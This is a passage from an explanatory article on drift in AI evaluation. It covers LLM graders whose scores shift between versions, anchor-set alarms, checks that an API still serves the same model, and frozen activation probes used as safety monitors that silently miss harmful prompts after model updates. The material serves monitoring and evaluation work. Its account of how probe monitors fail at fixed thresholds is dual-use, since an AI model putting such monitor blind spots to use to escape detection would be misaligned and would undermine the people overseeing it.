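A newer grader isn't always more accurate, however. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human labels with successive models' ratings of how relevant a passage was to a search query. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement from 56 to 36 per cent with one prompt and raised it from 39 to 45 per cent with another. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 with the first prompt, but in 5.7 per cent of cases it was wrong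 where the older version had been right.

Yang and colleagues compared judges on datasets with human labels and found a reliable gain only between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 points. Stronger judges were less affected by the order of the two answers, but the latest MiniMax judge still changed 15 per cent of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

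Moving to another provider's judge can be even more disruptive. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used five judges to rank nine chatbots from 4,000 pairs of replies on which users had voted. Agreement with the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached only 0.67. Price and size are therefore poor guides to which ranking a judge will produce. The result doesn't show that the cheaper models are better judges of correctness, because users may prefer a reply that is wrong.

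Most of this evidence concerns matters of opinion, such as the merit of a proposal or an essay. Graders have less room to differ when an answer is clearly right or wrong, so the large shifts in peer review may not carry over to mathematics or programming. Direct evidence is limited. Zhang and Yang had their six open-weight judges review 48 short Python programs, half of which contained a known bug. Qwen's scores hardly changed, and the rank agreement between its versions was 0.88. The change in Gemma's mean score could have been chance. The new Mistral judge was 0.79 SD more lenient but still distinguished good code from bad, although it had given nearly every proposal the same score. A change of grader can therefore affect scores even on checkable tasks, and a laboratory needs to test a new grader separately on each kind of task.

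## How can grader drift be detected and corrected?

A team can audit a new grader before adopting it only if the team knows the grader will change. A team using a hosted grader may not know, so when a chatbot's average score falls, the chatbot, the grader or both may have changed.

An anchor set, a fixed collection of items that the current grader rescores at intervals, can show whether the grader is responsible. The items usually have human labels. A fault in the chatbot can't affect these stored items, so if their scores change by more than random variation would explain, the grader must have changed. In *Beyond the Document* (2026), a study of AI agents, the judges regraded 60 earlier answers from each set of questions alongside later batches, without knowing which were old. Between 97 and 100 per cent of the pass-or-fail verdicts matched, which is good evidence that the judges had not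 drifted.

### Li's two alarms

Li used this idea to build a monitor with two alarms. The system alarm tracks the grader's scores for a sample of the product's new outputs and sounds when quality on some topic falls clearly below its usual level. The anchor alarm tracks the grader's scores for the anchors.

Before monitoring begins, people score each anchor from 0 to 1. During monitoring, the program picks one anchor at random for every five new outputs, has the current grader score it, and computes

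gap = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the grader and the humans agree, and a lower gap means the grader is stricter. The baseline is the grader's average gap over the whole anchor set at the start. It doesn't have to be 0.5, because the test is for changes in the grader, not disagreement with the humans.

The program then updates a running total of evidence, which starts at 1:

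new total = old total × (1 + bet × (baseline − gap))

This total tends to grow if the grader has become stricter. Another total, with the sign of the difference reversed, tends to grow if the grader has become more lenient. If the grader uses several rubrics, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness, each has its own pair of totals. The bet determines how strongly the totals react, and the program chooses it from earlier gaps only. The anchor alarm sounds when any total reaches

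threshold = 2 × number of rubrics / error rate

where the error rate is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

With one rubric and an error rate of 0.05, the threshold is 40. If the baseline is 0.50, the bet is fixed at 1, and the grader starts scoring every anchor 0.2 below the humans, the gap is 0.40 and each anchor multiplies the total by 1.10. The total is 37.4 after 38 anchors and 41.1 after 39, so the alarm sounds at the 39th anchor, or after about 195 new outputs. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which delays the alarm. If they alternated between 0.20 and 0.60, with the same average, the total would first pass 40 at the 45th anchor.

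A stricter grader also lowers the scores of new outputs, so it can set off the system alarm too. Li's rule therefore includes a waiting period of a set number of outputs after the system alarm. If the anchor alarm sounds before the system alarm or during the waiting period, the verdict is that the grader changed. If the waiting period ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the product changed.

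### Why can the team check after every item?

If the grader has not changed, the gaps average out to the baseline, so the multiplier averages 1 and each update works like a bet in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar, never borrows and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 dollars, however long they play. The same limit applies to each of the two totals, so the chance that either ever reaches 40 by luck is at most 2 in 40, or 5 per cent. The team can therefore check the totals after every anchor and stop at any time.

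An ordinary z-test gives no such protection. It compares the average of recent gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if an unchanged grader would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. That figure applies to a single test planned in advance. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. If the test is repeated after every item, the chance keeps rising, though more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data.

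### Two real changes of grader

Li tested the monitor on two human-rated datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Li ran 60 simulated streams for each condition, each with 1,200 items and a change at the 300th. The anchor set had 200 items.

In one experiment, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader raised average scores by up to 0.07 on most rubrics. The anchor alarm detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, typically about 500 items after the replacement. The rule never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test of attribution because the system alarm reacts only to falling scores.

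In the other experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the grader but had a stricter prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and 0.23 for summaries, enough to set off both alarms. With a waiting period of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 streams of chatbot answers. Extending the period to 300 items reduced these errors to 10. For summaries, the errors fell from 5 to 0 because the larger shift set off the anchor alarm sooner.

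In half of these streams the product had also got worse, but Li still counts "grader" as the correct verdict. This is because nobody can trust the system alarm once the grader has changed. A team that gets this verdict has to check the product again after fixing the grader, or it may miss a real fault.

The method also requires enough anchors. When Li used only 50 and re-scored one for every 20 items, the alarm caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4 of 60 streams. With the same anchors and an artificial shift of 0.25 towards strictness, the rule wrongly attributed the grader's change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries.

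According to Li, the usual practice in industry is to repeat a z-test after every observation. When nothing had changed, this test raised false alarms in 75 per cent of chatbot-answer streams and 67 per cent of summary streams, compared with 3 per cent of each for the anchor alarm. Page–Hinkley, a classical drift detector that Li tuned to avoid false alarms, raised few but caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8 per cent of chatbot-answer streams.

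### Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders

Li simulated the streams from real scores. Sunkavalli measured several version changes directly in a preregistered audit of 12 judges from four providers. The judges scored 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English.

On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not have noticed this 219-point difference.

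All five changes of version shifted the average by more than chance could explain. The last column gives the change in a measure of agreement with human scores that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| Change of version | Change in average score | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
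| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version shifts the scores while agreement with humans stays the same. The data refuted this, because agreement moved in four of the five cases and the result for Llama was inconclusive. The audit also tested whether correcting for strictness would change which judges agree best with humans. Some pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance could produce one of 0.107. Smaller effects remain possible because the test could not have detected them.

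Two other predictions also did not hold up. The best judge agreed with a trained human marker more closely than a second human did on only one of four sets of English essays. Sunkavalli also expected judges to let an overall impression influence their sub-scores more than trained markers do. This prediction narrowly passed its registered test, but the result reversed when judges and humans scored the same essays on the same criteria. Sunkavalli discloses these results and the deviations from the plan, but the only evidence of when the original plan was written is Sunkavalli's own version history.

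To check that each model name still referred to the same model, Sunkavalli had the judges score 12 extra essays at temperature zero at the start, at the change of day and at the end. Claude Sonnet 4 returned no scores for the 12 essays in one round because its provider had restricted access to it partway through the study. Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese scores and, as planned, did not replace it. Any request would have revealed the loss of access, so the audit does not show that 12 essays are enough to detect a silent change in a model, which was their purpose.

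### How many essays does a monitor need?

Sunkavalli used the audit's data to test a simple monitor, in which the old and new versions score the same essays and a t-test checks whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, the monitor detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift in Opus required about 100 essays.

The differences for individual essays varied widely, with standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. Even at 47, the standard error of the average difference is 10.5 points with 20 essays, so a shift of 19 could easily be luck. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points. The monitor's false alarm rate of about 5 per cent applies to a single use, so a team that runs it every week needs a method like Li's or a stricter threshold.

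### What did calibration repair?

In exploratory analyses added after registration, Sunkavalli also tested whether human-scored essays could be used to correct the judges' scores. Calibration worked well for tracking group averages over time. Without it, the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made an unchanged group of students appear to decline by 133 points. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 essays, the average false decline shrank to 0.1 points, and 95 per cent of individual calibrations would be accurate to within 13 points.

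The accuracy of individual essay scores improved much less. The judges' typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 160 after Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's average offset, and to 154 with a straight-line correction. Labelling ten essays was enough to reduce the error to 167, so labelling many more helped little.

The remaining errors matter when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays in the sample, judged against the human scores. Calibration cut this to 10 per cent but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1 to 16 per cent, so 26 per cent of essays still got the wrong result.

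### What do anchors miss?

An anchor set can't reveal drift on kinds of item it doesn't contain, and its average score barely changes when the drift affects only a small share of the anchors. If a grader becomes 0.2 points stricter on computer code only, and a tenth of the anchors contain code, the average falls by just 0.02. Li's test pools all topics because separate tests would leave fewer anchors for each topic and require a higher threshold. A team that cares about code needs enough code anchors to test them separately.

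A test of the average misses changes that cancel out, as Gemma's largely did, so a team should also check for changes in order and loss of resolution, using checks like those of Zhang and Yang.

Anchors also become outdated. Chatbots may start to write longer or better replies than any in the set, and people's idea of a helpful answer may change. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The team can score the old and new sets with the same grader before retiring the old one, to avoid mistaking a change in the anchors for a change in the grader.

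### Is the API still serving the same model?

Using a dated model name does not fully protect against drift. Facchini (2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*) had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to the dated version gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later. Taken together, the effects of names and universities on the investment had changed (p = 0.005), whereas a repeat five weeks later showed no detectable difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because no single effect passed the strictest test and Facchini had not stored the model name returned with each reply in 2025. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran.

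*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes one of several tests for such changes. The test compares an API's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model to check whether both sets could come from the same distribution. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this kind of test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and that differences in the software running a model could cause false alarms. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test requests and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that takes only one API reply per prompt and ranks it among many replies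 from a reference copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

Evaluators have no reference copy of a closed model, so they have to compare it with its own earlier behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token of its reply. Their test can detect a single step of further training, but many services do not reveal these probabilities.

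Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected model changes from replies alone. They used prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model's first token varies even at temperature zero. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which the same token comes up every time. They recorded 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later requested three more per prompt at each check. If both tokens are equally likely, three replies to one prompt will be identical by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts at once is about 1 in 1,000.

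Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found lasting changes in 8. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. However, no suitable prompts were found for about a fifth of the services examined.

Two other studies describe fuller records of a model's behaviour. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses 800 short requests for each check and logs every change and the stable periods between changes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model by the biases in its one-token replies, such as a preference for certain numbers when asked for a random one.

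These tests can react to changes too small to affect any grade, and they can't detect a change in the team's own grading prompt, like the one that caused the largest real shift in Li's experiments. A team could run a cheap identity test every day and re-score its anchors both on a fixed schedule and whenever the test detects a change.

### Which remedy should a team choose?

Once a team knows that its grader has changed or soon will, it has five main options:

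| Remedy | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an open-weight grader | Downloaded weights and suitable hardware | Its mistakes remain |
| Run old and new graders side by side | Access to both | Grading costs twice as much for a while |
| Recalibrate | Anchors scored by both graders or by people | Can't restore a changed order or lost resolution |
| Re-score everything | Stored outputs | Cost, if the collection is large |
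| Break the series | A note of when the grader changed | No comparison across the break |

Re-scoring everything is usually best if the team has stored the outputs and has good reason to trust the new grader, and it may cost less than people expect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, used a second judge to regrade the stored outputs of nine models in 437,508 calls. At the price in Li's study, about 0.16 cents for a short call to a strong grader, this would cost about $680. The two judges agreed on 99.6 per cent of verdicts, probably because most of the answers were objective. A team that re-scored a random sample first could have skipped most of the work.

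Re-scoring only some of the items can also help considerably. Zhang and Yang predicted which proposals the new Qwen judge would place in its top 30 per cent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the old scores reached 0.78, and calibration on anchors raised this to 0.83. A statistical model that used 80 to 150 of the new judge's scores reached 0.90 to 0.94.

Recalibration takes less work and is often enough for a team that only needs to follow an average. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed set of 32 human-rated conversations for this purpose. Each new judge scores the set, and a linear conversion gives its scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human ratings. Applying these conversions to phone calls with AI agents reduced the average distance between two judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29.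 Such a conversion can't improve how a judge ranks conversations, and most judges were still no better at picking the more successful of two calls than a rule that always chose the shorter one.

Studies disagree about how many anchors recalibration requires. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable benefit with fewer than about 40. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommends a straight-line correction with around 100 anchors and a more flexible one only with many more, such as 1,500. The right number depends on the task, so a team should set aside some human-scored items and check that the correction brings the grader's scores closer to the human scores.

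Running the old and new graders side by side shows how they differ on the outputs the team is grading now, which old anchors may not represent. This comparison works like the American bridge study of 1988, but the team has to run it while the old grader is still available. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with version 3.8, less than two months after releasing 3.7.

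An open-weight grader avoids this deadline if the team runs it on its own hardware. On someone else's servers it can still change, as the redirected Mistral model did. Software and rounding can cause some variation even on the team's own hardware. A grader from 2026 may also be less reliable on outputs from 2028. A sensible compromise is to use the best available grader for the main scores and a frozen open-weight grader to mark a sample as a steady reference.

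Breaking the series is the last resort when the old grader is gone and nobody kept the outputs. Researchers who have Perspective toxicity rates but not the scored text will be in this position once the service closes.

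## Does a frozen probe still work after the model changes?

Unlike a grader, a probe depends on the internals of one particular model, so it can fail when a developer trains that model further or replaces it, even if the probe's own files haven't changed. The team using the probe then has to check whether it still works, needs only a new threshold, or must be replaced.

### How a linear probe works

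Many probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest share the same alarming words. For example, a safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart how to kill a person.

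Tsatsos ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the activations after one layer, and averaged them over the last eight tokens. This gave 4,096 numbers per prompt. Tsatsos then standardised each number by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Finally, a procedure called logistic regression chose a weight for each number, plus an offset, so that unsafe prompts tend to score above zero and safe ones below. The score of a new prompt is

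score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆z₄₀₉₆ + b

where the z's are the standardised numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the offset. To freeze the probe is to keep all of this fixed, including the averages and standard deviations from the training prompts.

A probe might use only two activations, with training averages of 2 and 6 and standard deviations of 1 and 4. Its weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and its offset is −1. A prompt with activations of 3 and 10 has standardised values of 1 and 1, so its score is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. If an update to the model raises the second activation by 4 for every prompt, every score rises by 0.5, although neither the probe nor the prompts have changed.

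The weights have no meaning apart from the model, because the weight of 1.5 applies to the first number at one layer of one model, and the first number in another model may be unrelated. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same number of layers and activations per layer, so the weights fit without adjustment, but the probes did no better than chance. Even within one model, a probe can fail if someone uses a different layer, averages over different tokens, adds a chat template to the prompt or skips the standardisation.

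### Ranking and threshold

The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that score at or above the threshold, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that do. The probe's operating point is this pair of rates at the threshold in use.

Researchers often instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two harmful prompts score 3 and 5 and two benign prompts score 1 and 4, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.75.

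By this measure, Tsatsos's frozen probes did well. Tsatsos trained them on four base models, which have not yet been trained to chat, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. On XSTest, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

The activations had changed considerably, with the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotating by 17 to 35 degrees. This did little harm because a linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and part of the rotation was probably in directions that do not affect the score. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so a team has to test the probe itself.

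### Which updates make a probe stale?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found a much larger effect for some updates. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether the stakes are high, and whether it is a request the model should refuse or only resembles one. Each probe used the activation at the prompt's last token in one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each probe on different parts of the data.

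Duan then froze the probes and tried twelve updates to the model. Five quantised it, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. The other seven fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. All seven used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Duan kept the additional weights separate in three of them, merged them into the model in another three, and used QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model, in the last.

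Combining two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five versions gives 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them because three kinds of quantised model were not available for Gemma. Before the full run, Duan defined a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. Only probes with a starting AUROC of at least 0.75 counted.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
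|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

QLoRA did the most damage, although quantisation alone did almost none. According to Duan, this is because quantisation methods are designed to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning can rearrange its activations.

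The 2,520 cells are weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be. They come from only two models, the five versions of each probe share most of their training data, and merged LoRA is the same update as LoRA in another form, so nearly the same cells failed under both. But the difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is very large and appears in both models.

How often the probes degraded also depended on the property they measured. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cells for personal information and in 8 per cent for requests to refuse. The personal-information probes were weaker from the start, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information.

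Tsatsos may have found so little damage partly because the probes used XSTest, as Duan's most stable probes did. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals, ordinary probes tested on XSTest lost an average of 0.051 to 0.097 AUROC across layers. Nobody has yet separated the effects of the model, the property and the update.

### Realigning the activations

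Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that approximates the old activations from the new ones. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activations.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, 111 of which were stale enough to need repair. It repaired all 111, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising it above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but some results far exceeded it. AUROC for personal information had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the map matched activations from different prompts, realignment made the probes perform worse, so the successful maps had captured a real relation between the two models.

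### Can a probe fail while AUROC stays the same?

Duan's criteria are based on AUROC, so they do not show what happens at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the older model, set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, and then applied both unchanged to the newer model.

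AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another.

The probe's false-positive rate rose the most, from 1.01 per cent to 15.12 per cent, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79 per cent instead of 40. A team that measured misuse by the share of prompts flagged would have reported a surge even if misuse had not changed.

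The opposite happened between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the chat model. False positives fell to about 6 per cent of their former level, but the probe also caught only 37 per cent of harmful prompts, down from 74 per cent. This failure is more dangerous because fewer alarms look like an improvement. AUROC didn't reflect the failure either, falling only from 0.978 to 0.973.

It is less clear how often such large changes occur in ordinary use. Eight of the ten rises occurred in the nine comparisons that started from a base model. Most of these comparisons moved to the model's chat version, and Shire and Kim gave the chat models raw prompts without their usual template. In the other two rises, the prompt format changed along with the model. In five of the six comparisons that used chat models and kept the prompt format the same, the false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two. Large changes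 were also less common when Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of benign prompts, with the rate doubling or halving in 6 of the 18 comparisons instead of 11.

### How a shift in scores escapes AUROC

A simple model shows how the false-positive rate can move when AUROC does not. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold sits 2.326 standard deviations above their mean. The probe flags 1 per cent of them. Suppose also that the scores of harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean two standard deviations higher. An update then raises or lowers every score by half a standard deviation:

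| | Before the update | All scores rise by 0.5 | All scores fall by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from benign mean to threshold | 2.326 | 1.826 | 2.826 |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| True-positive rate | 37% | 57% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on which prompt in each pair scores higher, and adding the same amount to both scores can't change that. The false-positive rate changes because the scores have moved relative to the threshold. When the threshold is far out in the tail, even a small shift changes that rate by a large proportion. In Varshney (2026), *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, a larger shift in artificial scores reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5 to 55.0 per cent but left AUROC unchanged.

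The spread of the scores can change as well. If the benign scores rise by half a standard deviation and their standard deviation grows by a fifth, the threshold is (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 new standard deviations above the new benign mean, and the probe flags 6.4 per cent of benign prompts. If the scores of harmful prompts undergo the same transformation, the ranking of prompts stays the same and AUROC is still 0.92.

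AUROC can also understate a real loss of ranking, because it covers many thresholds that nobody would use. In Duan's study, the median fall for harmful prompts was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in the true-positive rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

A team can check the operating point without new labels if it kept the benign prompts it used to set the threshold. It runs those prompts through the new model and scores them with the frozen probe. The simplest check is to count how many reach the threshold.

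Shire and Kim also tried an estimate based on two moments of the scores, their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

estimated false-positive rate = share of a normal distribution above (T − μ) / σ

where T is the threshold. The team calculates this from the scores before and after the update and investigates if the rate has doubled or halved. The advantage over counting is that the estimate uses every score. With 1,000 prompts and a 1 per cent rate, a count rests on about ten prompts, and chance alone typically moves it by about three. The disadvantage is that the highest scores may not follow a normal distribution.

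The two methods did about equally well when Shire and Kim tested them on 156 combinations of an update, a dataset and a layer. The estimate flagged 92 per cent of cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90 per cent of the others. Counting flagged 94 per cent and cleared 89 per cent. A rule built from Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2 per cent of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. The estimate and counting use the same scores, so a team can easily run both.

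The estimate requires both the mean and the standard deviation. For a separate set of 63 cases, Shire and Kim recorded in advance how well the two together should explain the change in the false-positive rate. The rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22 cases. The mean and standard deviation together accounted for the change to within that factor in 17 of those 22 cases, and the mean alone did so in 9.

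If the rate has moved, the team can reset the threshold to the score that 1 per cent of the stored benign prompts reach under the new model. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold did not always restore the detection rate. The Mistral probe with the largest rise caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 40 per cent before the update.

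The stored prompts have to resemble those the probe will score in use. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied them to toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The thresholds caught only 19 to 34 per cent of these, because the toxic prompts in OR-Bench receive lower scores than the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

The labels also have to remain correct for the new model. A request for help with a murder is harmful whichever model receives it, but the labels for a lie-detection probe can become wrong, because the new model may answer honestly where the old one lied. In that case, the team has to collect and label the new model's answers.

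Resetting the threshold can't restore a probe's ability to rank examples correctly. In Varshney's artificial data, resetting it recovered 91 per cent of the accuracy lost to a large shift in scores, but only 17 to 37 per cent of the accuracy lost when the signal became weaker relative to the noise.

Realignment does not reliably restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map in 27 cases, including some fine-tuned models of their own. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 with the other. This does not contradict Duan's result, since Duan measured AUROC and did not specify how to fit the map. A team whose probe has lost AUROC should therefore realign the activations first and then check the threshold. Realigning the activations or adjusting the threshold changes the instrument, so the repaired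 probe needs a new version number.

### Is the information still there?

A frozen probe shows whether the old readout still works, but not whether the new model still contains the information, which may have moved to where the old weights miss it. To find out, researchers refit the probe, which means training another one on the new model's activations with the same kind of prompts and labels.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared a frozen probe with one refitted at each stage as a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model learned to write code by reinforcement learning. Each prompt assigned a task to each of several names, added some distracting words, and asked for the task that belonged to one of the names. The probes had to recover the correct task from the model's activations. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714,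 while the refitted probe's accuracy fell to 0.792.

Refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so the old weights no longer suited the model. The other half may remain lost because the model no longer has the information or because the refitted probe fails to find it, and Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that their comparison can't tell which. The refitted probe may have had too few training examples. It also looks at only one layer, so it misses information that has moved to another, and a linear probe misses information that the model now stores in a more complicated form.

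In Duan's study, refitted probes regained a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC across 42 cells. Most of the loss came from changes in how the models stored the information.

Bakker and Louizos built a more portable kind of probe, which represents each activation by its angles to a few hundred fixed examples instead of by the model's own coordinates. These probes usually worked well when transferred between models. But probes trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct reached an AUROC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.79. Someone who had only the transferred probes might have concluded that GPT-OSS contains no internal sign of whether its solution is right.

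A poor result from either kind of probe therefore does not prove that a concept has vanished from a model. Even a good result from a refitted probe may reflect information that the model does not use. In another test on the same Olmo model, the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend, although the model's own accuracy fell from 59 per cent to 51. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the lack of a trend does not prove that the information stayed constant.

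These limits matter when researchers use a frozen probe to measure a change in the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used two methods to train Qwen3-14B on invented documents, then used frozen probes to test how well each version still separated real things from fictional ones. AUROC was 0.84 for the original model, 0.75 after one method and 0.65 after the other. The training could have made the models' beliefs about what is real less distinct, or it could have made the probes less accurate at reading those beliefs. Nutter and colleagues also measured how likely each version was to describe things as real. For Harry Potter, the likelihood was 55 per cent in the version with the lowest AUROC, 25 per cent in the other trained version and 1 per cent in the original. This measure doesn't use the probes, so it is good evidence that the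 beliefs had changed.

### Why is a refitted probe a new instrument?

A refitted probe has new weights and new averages for standardising, often a new threshold, and sometimes a different layer. It may also rely on different cues. Tsatsos's results for Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model trained from it show how this can affect a comparison:

| Model | Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Trained on the base model | 0.908 |
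| Reasoning model | The same probe, frozen | 0.897 |
| Reasoning model | Refitted on the reasoning model | 0.930 |

A team that kept the frozen probe would report a slight fall, while a team that refitted it would report a rise. Both changes are about as large as the measurement uncertainty, but the refitted probe scored higher on all eight successors than the original probe had on the base model.

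With graders, a team can separate the grader's effect from the model's by having the old and new graders each mark both models' answers. This works less well with probes, because each probe is fitted to one model's activations. The refitted probe can be run on the old model, but it is then at the same disadvantage as the frozen probe on the new model. A team that wants to follow a property across versions should therefore report the frozen and refitted results side by side, clearly labelled, and start a new series for the refitted probe.

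### What to store with a probe

The weights alone are not enough to run a probe, let alone repair it. Most of what a team needs later is cheap to save when it first trains the probe:

| What to store | Why the team will need it |
|---|---|
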